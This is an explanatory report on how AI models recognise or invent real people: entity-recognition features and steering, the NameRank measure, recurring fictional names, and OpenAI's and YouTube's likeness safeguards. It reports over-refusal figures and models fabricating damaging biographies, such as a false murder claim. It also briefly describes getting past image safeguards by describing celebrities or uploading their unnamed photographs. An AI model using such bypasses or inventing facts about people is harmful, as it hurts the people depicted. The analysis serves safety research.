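To find names that a model did and did not know, the researchers first took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked the model about their attributes, such as a player's place of birth. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the names in between. Because these labels depend on the model's answers, a lucky guess or a fact the researchers didn't ask about could put a name in the wrong group.

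As a model reads, it turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, *x*. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that break this list down into a few parts from a large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + ... + b

Each *d* is a direction, usually called a feature. Each *a* measures how active that feature is, and *b* is a constant. Most features are inactive at any moment, which makes it easier to see what each one responds to. For every feature, the researchers calculated how often it was active on the last piece of a known name and subtracted how often it was active on the last piece of an unknown one. They chose the feature whose lowest score in any category was highest, so that it had to work for songs and cities as well as players. They found a feature for unknown names in the same way.

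The best features were in the middle layers of the network. In the smaller Gemma model, one was active for "Michael Jordan" and another for the misspelled "Michael Joordan". The same pair distinguished the film *12 Angry Men* from the nonexistent *20 Angry Men*.

Such a pattern could be a side effect with no influence on the answer, so the researchers changed the features and watched what happened. Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's internal state:

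new x = x + αd

where *α* sets the strength. They tried this on 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma model refuse almost every time. Adding the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly, and removing the "unknown" direction from the model's weights reduced them a great deal.

The unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player the researchers had made up. When they turned up the "known" feature, the model invented facts about him. Turning up the "unknown" feature made it refuse to answer about a famous player it normally recognised.

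The researchers also found part of the mechanism. Some components of the model normally attend to a name earlier in the text and copy facts linked to it into the answer. They attend more to known names, and adding the "unknown" feature reduced that attention even for those names.

This is good evidence that the features help determine whether a model refuses or answers, at least in small models. However, the researchers used large additions, about twice the size of the model's normal internal state, and the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama. Nobody has published a similar study of the ChatGPT version that Holmen used. False recognition is one plausible explanation for its output, and *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) cites earlier work in which a "known answer" feature activated wrongly and the model made something up.

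Even when a signal correctly indicates that a model recognizes a name, the biography it generates may be false. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) interprets such signals as measures of familiarity, not truth. Familiarity reflects how often a name appeared in training. An "unknown" signal also doesn't prove that a person doesn't exist. There are surely real men called Wilson Brown, and a model trained on no text about them will treat their name much as it treats an invented one.

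Asking the model directly doesn't help much. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller Gemma model whether it was sure it knew a name, its answers were biased towards "yes" even for unknown names, and steering changed this only slightly.

### NameRank and the problem of fluent false biographies

Researchers cannot inspect the internal features of most commercial models, so they have to judge whether a model recognises a name from its answers. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, introduced a score called NameRank for this purpose. They asked 36 models about 4,685 people and things, including researchers, athletes, competition winners and software projects. In each question, they gave a name and a short description, such as "a professor of mathematics at MIT", and told the model to answer "unknown" if it did not recognise the name.

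Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then judged every answer against a reference text about the right person. An answer counted as recognition only if it contained at least one specific fact that was true of that person, hard to guess, and absent from the question. NameRank is the share of models that passed:

NameRank = (number of models that recognise the name) / 36

Li's own score is 0.22, or eight models. Recent winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics averaged 0.98, ordinary researchers 0.40, and gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad 0.12. Li and Shi conclude that models learn names mainly through named work such as papers and software, and that winning a medal alone has little effect. They did not sample private citizens, but someone like Holmen would presumably score close to zero.

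As a check, Li and Shi put invented people through the same process. The invented people scored 0.02 at most, so the judge rarely accepted a life story just because it was plausible. Differences between names explained 56% of the variation in the verdicts, compared with 9% for differences between models.

Simpler measures, such as counting every answer other than "unknown", would have treated many false biographies as recognition. Some of the models never refuse, so by that count they would have appeared to know everybody. About a third of the answers that weren't refusals failed the judge's test. Some were only vague, while others confidently described a life the person had not led.

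One could also compare each answer with the reference text using text embeddings, which are similar for texts on similar subjects. Answers that passed the judge's test had an average similarity of 0.88 to the reference, compared with 0.80 for those that failed, but the groups overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them. An invented biography of a computer scientist is still about computer science, often the right branch of it. The worst cases were fabricated biographies of little-known researchers with common names.

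Scoring an answer by how much of the reference text it covers has a different weakness, because it rewards repeating facts from the question. For 11 creators, Li and Shi added the person's best-known project to the question, such as the software library LangChain for Harrison Chase. Under an earlier scoring rule, the models seemed to recognise the creators better, but they were only repeating the project's name. Under the final rule, the average change was −0.01. Similarly, if a user names her former employer and describes his career, a story that repeats those facts does not show that the model recognised him.

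Li and Shi also asked three leading models to compare pairs of names and choose the one they had more information about. The choices tracked how famous the people were, but had almost no relation to how well each model had answered questions about the names it recognized. The models were better at identifying invented people. In 684 comparisons between an invented person and someone the model recognized, a model chose the invented one only once.

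A pass from the judge is weak evidence that a biography is accurate, because one correct fact can be enough to earn it. If the judge had assessed ChatGPT's answer about Holmen, it might have failed the answer for the false murder claims, or passed it because the details about Trondheim and the three sons were correct. Anyone checking a biography for harm has to verify the damaging claims, whether or not the model recognises the name.

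### Invented people with the same names

When users ask for a fictional expert, models tend to reuse a few names. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, sent prompts of this kind to nine versions of Claude, a range of GPT models and one version of Gemini. They used 30 prompts for one character and, for many of the models, another 30 for two. The table gives the highest rate they found for each family:

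| Model family | Favourite name | Share of single-character answers | Usual partner | Share of two-character answers with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Elena Vasquez | 67% | Marcus Chen | 23% |
| Gemini | Aris Thorne | 93% | Lena Petrova | 37% |
| GPT | Elara Voss | 23% | None | None |

Brzozowski and Chung argue that models produce these names as pairs, far more often than chance would predict. Their figures for Claude support a weaker version of this claim. In the version with the 23% rate, Elena Vasquez appeared in 60% of the two-character answers and Marcus Chen in 30%, so they would have appeared together in 18% by chance. Across all nine versions, the pair appeared 26 times, about twice as often as chance would predict. The habit had also faded by Claude Opus 4.7, the newest version tested, which used Elena Vasquez in only 10% of single-character answers, so current models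 may well use other names more often.

The names now appear where readers expect real people. Brzozowski and Chung found the names Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen on a volcano website's staff page, along with stories of their expeditions. Other pages gave the names to supposed professors, satisfied customers and course reviewers. The searches were for these names, so they cannot show how common such pages are.

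A clinic's website listed Elena Vasquez and two colleagues as therapists, with portraits from a free stock photo site. Brzozowski and Chung treat the portraits as proof that the therapists are invented, which goes a little too far, since a careless clinic could use a stock photo for a real therapist. But even if the therapists are invented, the portraits show real women, who appear to practise under names that aren't theirs.

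Brzozowski and Chung searched Zenodo, a public research archive, for two journals that do not exist and found 1,655 papers listed as published in them. Most were dated between 2020 and 2023, although Zenodo had registered 99% of them in March and April 2026. The most frequent author name was Elena Vasquez, which appeared on 77 papers even though it was not used in the search. They note that real people called Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen certainly exist, and they cannot rule out that some of the names they studied belong to real researchers. A real Elena Vasquez who applied for a university job could find these papers mixed up with her own.

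### What a register of first names can show

Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, checked whether invented characters have names that real people use. They generated 44,782 stories with 20 models in four languages, and looked up the characters' first names in official records. They also tried a simple remedy for repetition, which was to forbid each model its 20 most frequent names. These are the shares of characters whose first names were on record:

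| Language | No instructions about names | 20 most frequent names forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| English | 52.2% | 20.2% |
| Spanish | 65.0% | 26.8% |
| French | 75.7% | 41.3% |
| German | 42.7% | 8.7% |

The results cannot be compared across languages because the name records differ. The American list covers births from 1880 to 2008, while the German one covers only babies born in Berlin in 2023. But within each language, forbidding the usual names clearly made the models use more made-up ones. The models also began to repeat new names, such as "Hemlock" in the output of one Gemma model.

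Most of the names on record were not the ones parents choose most often. In French, "Leo" was the most common name in both the stories and the records, but 16.6% of the characters had it, compared with only 0.7% of the babies.

A first name on record shows only that some parents have used it. The researchers ignored surnames, so a character called Leo would pass with any surname. A first name missing from the records doesn't prove that a character is fictional either, since a real person may have a rare name or come from another country.

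Mozo Quesada and colleagues also developed a method that has the model propose several sets of names and rejects those used too often. This reduced the chance that two randomly chosen characters share a name from 7.3% to 0.4%, and kept the share of recorded names much closer to the original. Greater variety helps real people named Elena Vasquez, who would see their name less often in invented biographies. But it doesn't make accidental matches rarer overall, because every ordinary name belongs to real people.

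### Why common names almost always belong to someone

Multiplying shares, as with the bookkeeper's details, gives the expected number of people with a full name. If that number is *m*, the chance that at least one such person exists is roughly

1 − e⁻ᵐ

where *e* is about 2.718. The table applies this to a country with 50 million adults, using made-up shares:

| Name | Share with the first name | Share with the surname | Expected bearers | Chance of at least one |
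|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common first name and surname | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | Almost 100% |
| Common first name, rare surname | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50,000 | 2 | 86% |
| Rare first name and surname | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 0.02 | 2% |

First names and surnames are not independent either. A Norwegian first name usually comes with a Norwegian surname, so the estimate is too low for typical combinations and too high for unusual ones.

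A model that avoided every name belonging to a real person could use almost no ordinary names. It would also protect very few people, because a story about a volcano expert called Marcus Chen is not about the hundred or so Marcus Chens who work in other fields. But a rare name can identify someone by itself. If only one man is called Arve Hjalmar Holmen, readers will take the text to be about him, and even an author who had never heard of him might be held responsible for it.

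Models can also confuse people who share a name. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) examined whether five models' internal states group mentions of the same person or thing together and separate different ones that share a name. On measures similar to precision and recall, the models scored between 0.66 and 0.9. They separate namesakes fairly well, but make enough errors that a model could attribute one person's conviction to another. Li and Shi reduced this risk by including a job and an employer in their questions. They also cite earlier work by Li in which researchers with common East Asian surnames were about half as likely to be recognised, perhaps because their names are harder to link to one person.

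### Bearing a name, being known and being the subject

It helps to ask separately whether someone bears the name, whether the model knows that person, and whether a reader would take the text to be about them. The answers often differ:

| Text | Does someone bear the name? | Does the model know that person? | Would a reader take it to be about them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's answer about Holmen | Yes | Probably very little, if anything | Yes |
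| A short story with a scientist called Elena Vasquez | Yes, many people | Probably not | Not normally |
| A clinic's page with a therapist called Elena Vasquez | Yes, many people | Probably not | Yes, if one of them is a therapist nearby |
| A match report about Michael Jordan | Yes, many people | Yes, the basketball player | Yes, the basketball player |
| A question about the made-up player Wilson Brown | Almost certainly | No | Only if a real Wilson Brown plays basketball |

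Directories and web searches can show whether anyone has a particular name, though someone nearly always does if the name is common. A model's internal features or a test like NameRank can show whether the model has learned about one of those people. None of these methods can establish whom a text is about, because that depends on the request, the other details in the text and where it appears.

The danger is greatest when, as in Holmen's case, the model's training data contains little about a person and readers have good reason to think the text is about him. With more data about him, the model would have some chance of getting the facts right. Web search helps by giving the model sources to check, but a search for a common name may return information about someone else.

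Conversely, a model can describe a real person without using his real name. If output C reused a real bookkeeper's life but called him Marcus Chen, a search for that name would lead to other people, and checking whether the model recognised it would not show where the story came from. The bookkeeper's neighbours could still recognise him from the details.

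## How OpenAI's image and video products screen for real people

People make more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). Staff cannot check each one for real people, so software must do this while the user waits. With each major model, OpenAI publishes a system card, a document that describes the model's risks, safeguards and test results. The cards from 2023 to 2026 explain what the software checks and record several changes in the company's policy on real people.

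### What ChatGPT Images 2.5 checks

OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.5 in September 2026, with two versions for developers called Sunburst and Flare. It keeps people from reference photographs more recognisable than its predecessor did. That helps a user who wants a birthday portrait of her father, but also one who wants to fake a picture of her ex-husband. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the company acknowledges that the added realism could make deepfakes more convincing if there were no safeguards. Its software looks for violations at three points:

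1. Before a request reaches the image model, a language model compares it with OpenAI's policies and refuses it if it breaks them.
2. A "safety reasoning model", which OpenAI trained to reason about the intent of prompts and about its content policies, examines the text and any uploaded images. The system considers them together, because a harmless photograph and a harmless-sounding instruction can add up to a malicious edit.
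3. The same reasoning model examines the finished picture and can block it before the user sees it.

Each check tests for a policy breach, so a person's identity matters only where a policy depends on it. The card does not describe how the reasoning model identifies people, and it mentions no facial recognition system or database of known faces. The model presumably uses the request, the uploaded images and any faces it learned in training.

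If so, output B is the easiest of the three sample pictures to screen, because the name is in the request and can be checked before any picture exists. The photograph uploaded for output D strongly suggests that the result will show a real person, although the user could have uploaded a generated face. The request for output A, the portrait of the accountant, contains no clue, so only the check of the finished picture could reveal a real face. A reasoning model might recognise a film star, but it would be unlikely to recognise the person whose face appeared in response to a prompt for a blue T-shirt, so that picture would probably pass all three checks.

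OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes an earlier classifier that sorts uploaded images into those with a photorealistic child, those with a photorealistic adult and those with neither. OpenAI built it mainly to stop users from editing photographs of children. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, it found 99% of the photorealistic people, and 90.5% of the images it flagged contained one. But it would flag a realistic portrait of an invented person as well as a photograph of a real one, because it detects only that a picture shows a person.

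OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), which covers the previous image model, gives the best idea of how much the prompt and image checks each contribute. OpenAI generated 3,112 images from prompts designed to break its rules. Another model judged each image ten times, and by consensus 685 violated a policy. The image check would have caught 598 of these (87.3%) and the prompt check 529 (77.2%). Together they would have caught 658 (96.1%), including 60 that only the prompt check would have caught.

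In thinking mode, the model reasons about a request and can search the web before it draws. It produced fewer violating images in this mode, 6.7% compared with 22.0%, but the checks caught only 87.5% of them. These figures cover all of OpenAI's policies, including those on violence and self-harm, so they do not show how well either check catches violations involving a real person's likeness.

### Consent in Sora 2

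OpenAI set a stricter rule for Sora 2, a video generator it released on 30 September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), users could not generate videos of public figures from text. The company also blocked videos of other real people unless they had consented through a feature called cameo, which let users record their own likeness for the model to use. At first it restricted uploads of photorealistic images of people and allowed no video uploads.

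OpenAI later renamed cameos "characters". OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) explains how they worked by March 2026. A character included a person's appearance and voice. Its owner decided who could use it and could withdraw permission at any time. The owner could also see and delete every video that contained it, including other users' drafts. An optional setting blocked embarrassing situations and major changes to the owner's appearance.

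Such consent greatly simplifies the technical problem. Suppose a user wants a video of her friend dancing on the moon and selects the friend's character. Her selection identifies the friend, so the service can look up whether the friend has given her permission without examining any faces. If the developer also wants to confirm that the finished video shows the friend, it only has to compare the face with one recording, which avoids nearly all the chance matches that searching a large gallery would produce. OpenAI has not said that it made such comparisons.

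However, this works only for people who have enrolled. Sora 2 also had to block depictions of everyone else, and for them the search was as open-ended as before. A user could describe an actor without naming him or selecting a character, and the filters would have to detect who matched the description. Testers had already obtained pictures of public figures this way from an earlier image model, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). A developer could avoid having to identify anyone by refusing to generate realistic people unless the user selects a character, but that would also rule out invented people like the accountant.

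### Changes in policy

In 2023 OpenAI tried to keep all public figures out of DALL·E 3's pictures. ChatGPT refused some requests and rewrote others, replacing "Kim Jong-un" with "a political leader" and "Lebron James" with "a professional basketball player". Even when the prompt named no one, an early version of the model sometimes drew public figures in response to prompts such as "a famous pop-star", so OpenAI added a classifier to detect and remove such pictures after generation.

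The first version of Sora, released in December 2024, also removed public figures' names from prompts. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) adds that rewriting prompts made a private person's name less likely to produce an unwanted likeness. Only a limited group of users could upload images or videos of people.

OpenAI relaxed its policy in March 2025, when it added image generation to its GPT-4o model. Users could now make pictures of adult public figures, subject to the same limits on sexual, violent and hateful material as edits of uploaded photographs. Public figures who objected could opt out. The company's head of model behaviour defended the opt-out in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, arguing that OpenAI should not decide who is "important enough" to count as a public figure, and that anyone the models could depict should be able to decide for themselves.

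The opt-out allows political satire and educational pictures that the old policy blocked, and it means OpenAI doesn't have to define "public figure". But the company still has to recognise the people on the opt-out list whenever they appear. People also have no reason to opt out unless they know that a model can draw them, which a politician may well assume but a private person probably won't.

Sora 2 returned to requiring consent six months later. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI tightens guardrails around celebrity deepfakes after pressure from Bryan Cranston* reports that the actor's likeness appeared in Sora 2 videos within weeks, although he had opted out. In a joint statement with OpenAI and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Cranston expressed concern for all performers and thanked the company for improving its guardrails. OpenAI did not explain what it had changed.

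The same article describes Sora 2 as having launched with an opt-out for celebrities, but according to the system card, living people had to opt in from the first day. If the card is accurate, Cranston did not need to opt out, and the filters failed to enforce a rule that already protected him.

Rosenberg explains in *Forgiveness Before Permission* that OpenAI's rule allowed depictions of celebrities who had died. Users took advantage of this gap to make many disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr., and OpenAI then restricted such videos and apologised to his family. It also announced that estates and other authorised representatives could ask it to exclude a person's likeness.

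Rosenberg objects that OpenAI acted only after the damage was done and left estates to search for misuse themselves. That criticism is fair in King's case, since his estate was easy to find and the videos were predictable. It is harder to apply to historical figures in general, because a dead person cannot record a character, and if every depiction needed permission, nobody could make an educational video about someone with no known heirs.

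On 23 March 2026, OpenAI announced that users could make Sora videos from photographs of family and friends. Users first had to declare that the people in the photographs had consented and that they had the right to upload the images. This declaration is much weaker evidence of consent than a character, because the person in the photograph does nothing and may never learn of the video. A user who wants to humiliate a former partner can make it just as easily. OpenAI partly compensated by applying stricter limits to these videos than to those with characters, and even stricter limits to those made from photographs of children and young-looking people.

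The next day, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes the decision largely to a shortage of computing power, though OPB's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026) also mentions the criticism of Sora deepfakes. OpenAI also said that it would not support video generation in ChatGPT, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* confirms that the app and website closed on 26 April 2026 and gives 24 September as the closing date for developers' access.

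Sora's consent system ended when the app closed. The card for Images 2.5 describes no similar system for still images and does not mention the 2025 opt-out list.

### What the published figures measure

To test Images 2.5, OpenAI used prompts designed to produce violations and sorted the results by policy. Fabricated or compromising depictions of real people do not have a category of their own. They belong to "Other", along with religious figures, religious satire, attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules, and requests based on images. These are the results for that category:

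| Model | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 77.9% | 20.6% | 1.53% |
| Images 2.0 | 72.3% | 25.6% | 2.08% |

The differences in the last column are not statistically significant, so the newer models may be no safer than Images 2.0 in this respect.

The failure rate for real people could be much higher than the category's 1.64%. Suppose the category contained 1,000 prompts, 100 of them about real people. About 16 prompts would produce an unsafe picture. Depending on how many of those pictures showed a real person, the failure rate for real people could be anywhere from zero to 16%. OpenAI has not published the breakdown needed to calculate it.

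The percentage also looks low partly because three-quarters of the prompts produced a safe picture anyway. If every blocked attempt would have produced an unsafe picture, the checks missed about one unsafe picture in 16. The same calculation gives about one in 170 for the sexual category, where 10.4% of prompts produced a safe picture.

Software also labelled the pictures as safe or unsafe, and OpenAI warns that these labels may contain errors. Some errors involving real people would be hard to notice. For example, the test could count a picture of a private citizen in a compromising scene as safe if neither the safety model nor the grading software recognised him.

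OpenAI tested Sora 2's safety filters by running thousands of adversarial prompts through a version of the model that did not refuse requests, then checking whether the filters caught the unsafe videos and allowed the harmless ones. For adult nudity and sexual content that used someone's likeness, the filters blocked 98.40% of unsafe videos and allowed 97.60% of harmless ones. For sexual content without a likeness, the figures were 96.04% and 96.20%.

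But a filter could achieve 98.40% without recognising anybody. If it blocked nearly all nudity, it would block nearly all nude videos of real people too. That protection is useful, since blocking a sexual deepfake helps the victim whether or not the software recognises her. But the figure doesn't measure whether the filter would block a fully clothed video of Cranston advertising a product he has no connection to, where the likeness is the only problem.

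Neither card reports how often the checks misjudge whether a picture shows a real person. Measuring that would require a test with both pictures known to show real people and pictures known to show invented ones. The Images 2.5 card also doesn't report how often the checks block acceptable requests, because every prompt in its main test was adversarial.

The GPT-4o addendum reported that, on prompts from outside testers, allowing the chat model to refuse requests raised the share of harmful requests that the system handled safely from 95.5% to 97.1%. But it also lowered the share of acceptable requests that the system fulfilled from 94.1% to 85.6%.

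The DALL·E 3 system card comes closest to measuring how often real people appear in generated images, but it covers only public figures. OpenAI gave the model 500 synthetic prompts requesting public figures. A classifier detected faces in the images, GPT-4 identified them, and people reviewed its labels. Public figures appeared in 2.5% of images from the early version and in none from the released version, although a true rate of up to about 0.6% could still produce no cases in 500.

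OpenAI also tested the system on 500 prompts from early users that had seemed likely to produce public figures. About 0.7% still did, which is three or four pictures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of the prompts, the image system blocked 29.0%, and the rest produced pictures without public figures. These rates cover the whole system, so they do not measure how accurate the output classifier was or how many invented faces it mistook for famous ones. The count also depended on GPT-4 recognising the faces, which is reasonable for famous people but would not work for private individuals.

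The first Sora card describes a filter for misuse of likeness but gives no figures for it. It does report a test of a classifier that separates "realistic" from "fictitious" children, which wrongly flagged 323 of 1,050 fictitious ones. OpenAI used "fictitious" for animated, cartoon and sketched pictures. A photorealistic picture of a child who does not exist would presumably count as realistic, so the test concerned the picture's style rather than whether the child exists.

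### YouTube's search for enrolled people

YouTube also relies on enrolment, but it searches for likenesses after a video is uploaded, whichever program made it. According to YouTube's help pages, participants must be over 18 and own or manage a channel. They submit a government-issued identity document and a short video of their face, from which YouTube creates a template. Software then scans each new upload once for the faces of everyone enrolled. This requires detecting other people's faces too, but YouTube says that it discards those scans immediately and cannot identify anyone who has not enrolled.

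YouTube sends each match to the enrolled person, who can request removal or leave the video online. This is a sensible way to handle false matches, because people can usually tell at a glance whether a face is their own. If they request removal, YouTube decides whether to grant it. According to Digital Watch's *YouTube expands AI likeness detection tool to more creators*, it considers whether the video is realistic, whether it carries an AI label, and whether viewers could uniquely identify the person. It also makes exceptions for parody and satire.

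Since August 2026, an enrolled person's claim has also been able to block a video completely. *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026) lists four grounds on which the uploader can dispute such a claim: the person consented; the video is parody, satire or in the public interest; it was not altered or made with AI; or the claimed content does not appear in it. The third ground covers cases where the software flags genuine footage of the right person, and the fourth covers cases where it mistakes another face for theirs. YouTube acknowledges that the tool sometimes flags real footage and misses fakes, but it has not published an error rate for either.

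In September 2026, YouTube added voice recognition to its likeness detection system to make matches more accurate (Macdonald, 2026, *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*). On 4 December it began to introduce a tool that finds AI imitations of participating artists' singing (Diab, 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*). People who have not enrolled can still file a privacy complaint about a fake, but they have to find the video first.

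## A procedure for judging outputs and a way to test it

OpenAI and YouTube both screen for pictures of real people, but neither has published how often its software makes mistakes. The procedure proposed below puts the evidence from the earlier experiments into an order that a service could follow as it generates output, but nobody has tested the combination.

1. Look for a name, a photograph or a link in the request and in earlier messages.
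2. If the request contains details about someone, estimate whether together they single out one person.
3. Estimate whether the model knows that person.
4. Compare the finished picture with the faces of people who have enrolled, if the service has any.
5. Decide what to do according to the stakes.

### Gathering the evidence

The first step takes little effort and often settles the judgment. It should also include checking for phrases such as "my old boss", which refer to a real person without identifying them, and recording whether the user wants facts or fiction.

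An uploaded photograph deserves at least as much attention as a name. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* that ChatGPT refused to draw celebrities they named, but usually complied when they uploaded a celebrity's photograph without a name and asked for a new picture of the same person. Viewers who saw the celebrity's name above each picture could tell the generated ones from real photographs only 52% of the time, no better than guessing.

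The second step matters most for output C, the story about an unnamed bookkeeper. The software estimates how many people fit the description, allowing for details that tend to go together. It should not search the web for a match. A search would improve the estimate, but it would also deanonymise the bookkeeper, which the service is trying to prevent, and leave the bookkeeper's name in the service's logs. A language model may work out the name even without a search, so the developer would have to keep it out of both the answer and the stored records.

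For the third step, a developer can measure dispersion in advance for images, or read known-entity features for text. If an image model has not learned a woman's face, a picture made from her name alone probably won't resemble her, although it still refers to her. In text, an unfamiliar name is a warning that the model may invent facts. ChatGPT probably had little information about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, and it falsely claimed he had committed two murders. When a user asks a factual question about someone whose name the model does not know, the service should look for sources or decline to answer.

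The fourth step can catch a likeness even when nothing in the request pointed to one. Suppose 1,000 people have enrolled and the recogniser's false match rate is one in a million, so about one invented face in 1,000 matches somebody. Suppose also that one portrait in 10,000 reproduces an enrolled person's face, and that the recogniser finds 95% of these. A match then has about a 9% chance of being right. That chance could be lower, because error rates measured on real photographs may not hold for generated images.

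### How likely is likely enough?

Whether 9% is enough depends on what the picture shows. Let *p* be the probability that the output depicts a real person. The service can treat the person as real, which might mean adding a label, asking about consent or refusing, or it can treat the person as invented. If it treats an invented person as real, the user suffers a needless question or loses a picture, at a cost of C_false. If it treats a real person as invented, that person suffers the harm, at a cost of C_miss. On average,

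cost of treating the person as real = (1 − p) · C_false

cost of treating the person as invented = p · C_miss

The first is lower when (1 − p) · C_false < p · C_miss. Adding p · C_false to both sides gives C_false < p · (C_false + C_miss), so the service should

act if p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

where acting means treating the person as real.

For a harmless portrait like output A, the two mistakes are about equally bad, so the threshold is 50%. For a sexual image, suppose a miss is 50 times worse than a false alarm. The threshold is then 1/51, or about 2%. With a 9% match, the service should release the accountant's portrait but block a sexual picture with the same face.

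Nobody has measured the figure of 50. If a miss is 10 times worse than a false alarm, the threshold is 9%, and if it is 200 times worse, the threshold is 0.5%. The choice is also awkward because the developer sets the ratio but isn't directly harmed by either error. False alarms harm the user, and misses harm the person in the picture. Developers could at least publish the ratios they use so that others can object to them.

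The probability also has to concern the tie that causes the harm. A sexual picture can hurt a woman if it resembles her or if it carries her name, so either resemblance or reference is enough. The harm from a false accusation in a story depends on reference. Someone who objects to the use of his photograph is complaining about origin, so a low probability of resemblance or reference does not address his complaint.

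Many cases allow a milder response than refusing. Suppose output C makes the bookkeeper a thief, a needless refusal costs 1, and a miss costs 10. The model could instead change his town and other details. This costs 0.1, because the story becomes slightly worse, and roughly halves the chance that readers can identify him, which is about what Wen and Li found when they replaced true details with false ones. The average costs are:

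| Response | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Write the story as requested | 10p |
| Change the details | 0.1 + 5p |
| Refuse | 1 − p |

Changing the details is the best option when *p* is between 2% and 15%. Below that range the model should write the story as requested, and above it the model should refuse.

### Objections to judging at generation time

Models have much more information about famous people than about private ones, so the third step could protect Jodie Foster and overlook almost everyone else. Models can fail to recognise even people with some public record. The engineers OpenAI credits on GPT-5's system card average only 0.09 on NameRank, Li and Shi's measure of how many models recognise a name.

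The best reply is that a model can also do less to people it has learned little about. An image model that has never learned a private woman's face cannot draw it unless the user supplies it, usually by uploading a photograph, and the first step detects this. A user who wants a story about her has to type her name or facts about her life. The reply fails for people whose faces a model has learned without their names, like the person in the T-shirt photograph. Nothing in the request identifies that person, and the fourth step helps only if they have enrolled. Developers can reduce this risk by removing duplicates from the training data.

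A second objection is that a refusal can give information away. Kramer and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT occasionally refused to redraw a particular celebrity, such as Tom Hanks, from an unlabelled photograph, and concluded that it had recognised him. A stalker could exploit the same behaviour by uploading a stranger's photograph, or by typing in names to find out who has asked for protection. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) considers a similar attack on models from which a developer has deleted someone's record. The attacker, who sees only the model's answers, measures, among other things, how closely they resemble 100 stock ways of saying "I don't know", because an unusual refusal may reveal that a record was deleted.

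A refusal leaks information about whether a service recognises a name. If the service refuses 90% of requests with names it recognises and 10% of requests with altered names, a single refusal multiplies by nine the odds that it recognises the name.

A service can avoid this by basing refusals on what the user asks for rather than on whom the model recognises. If it refuses every request for a sexual picture that includes a full name, "Jodie Foster" and "Jolie Fuster" get the same answer. Some of those names will belong to invented characters, but when such a request includes a full name, the chance that the user means a real person is far above 2%, so the cost rule would block it anyway.

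Refusing every name does not work for harmless portraits, because it would block a user's birthday picture of her father. For these portraits, the service could draw an invented face for anyone who has opted out, as it would for a name it had never learned. The user could not tell whether the person had opted out or was unknown to the service, but she might then post the invented face under the person's name.

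The gallery of faces used in the fourth step is itself sensitive biometric data. Article 9 of the GDPR gives special protection to biometric data that an organisation uses to identify people, and someone whose face template leaks cannot change her face as she would a password. A service can often do without a gallery. For output D, it can use the uploaded photograph and then delete it. For a friend who has agreed to appear, as in Sora, it needs only that friend's template.

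Only an open-ended search needs a gallery, and the service can limit that gallery to people who asked to be in it and can delete their templates when they leave. This leaves out people who are afraid to hand over a photograph, and they may have the most to fear from deepfakes. Including everybody would close that gap, but it would threaten privacy more than most of the pictures the gallery could stop.

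### What the test should contain

A developer who adopted the procedure would need to know how often it is wrong. A test should label resemblance, reference and origin separately, because each kind of item below has a different combination of the three:

| Test item | Does the output resemble a real person? | Does it refer to one? | Does it come from that person's data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real name, face learned | Yes | Yes | Yes, from training |
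| Real name, face not learned | No | Yes | Not the face |
| Altered name | No | No | No |
| Namesake: the researcher Michael Jordan | Probably the basketball player | The researcher | Probably the player's photographs |
| Look-alike | Yes | No | No |
| Unnamed but identifying description | Depends on the description | Yes | Yes, from the request |
| Uploaded photograph, face kept | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the request |
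| Uploaded photograph, face replaced | No | Usually not | Yes, from the request |
| Clear fiction | No | No | No |

A filter that flags every name would do well on the real names and fail on the altered ones. A face recogniser would handle the uploaded photographs but wrongly flag the look-alikes. With a single label for "real person", the namesake case would have no correct answer, because the output refers to one man and looks like another.

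Origin is the hardest label to get right, because most developers do not disclose their training data. A tester could establish the correct label by recruiting volunteers and training an open model further on photographs of only half of them. Webster and colleagues controlled their training data in a similar way. Any likeness to the other half must be a coincidence, provided that the original model had not already learned their faces. The tester can then use the outputs that most resemble these people as look-alikes.

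The descriptions need controls too. Testers can take details from volunteers' lives and remove the direct identifiers, as Lermen and colleagues did with online profiles. But if the real descriptions contain unusual details and the invented ones are vague, software could score well by treating any unusual detail as a sign of a real person. Testers should therefore pair each real description with an invented one whose details are about as rare. Some of the fiction should also be realistic, because a story about a dragon is too easy to recognize as invented.

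### Consent of the people in the test

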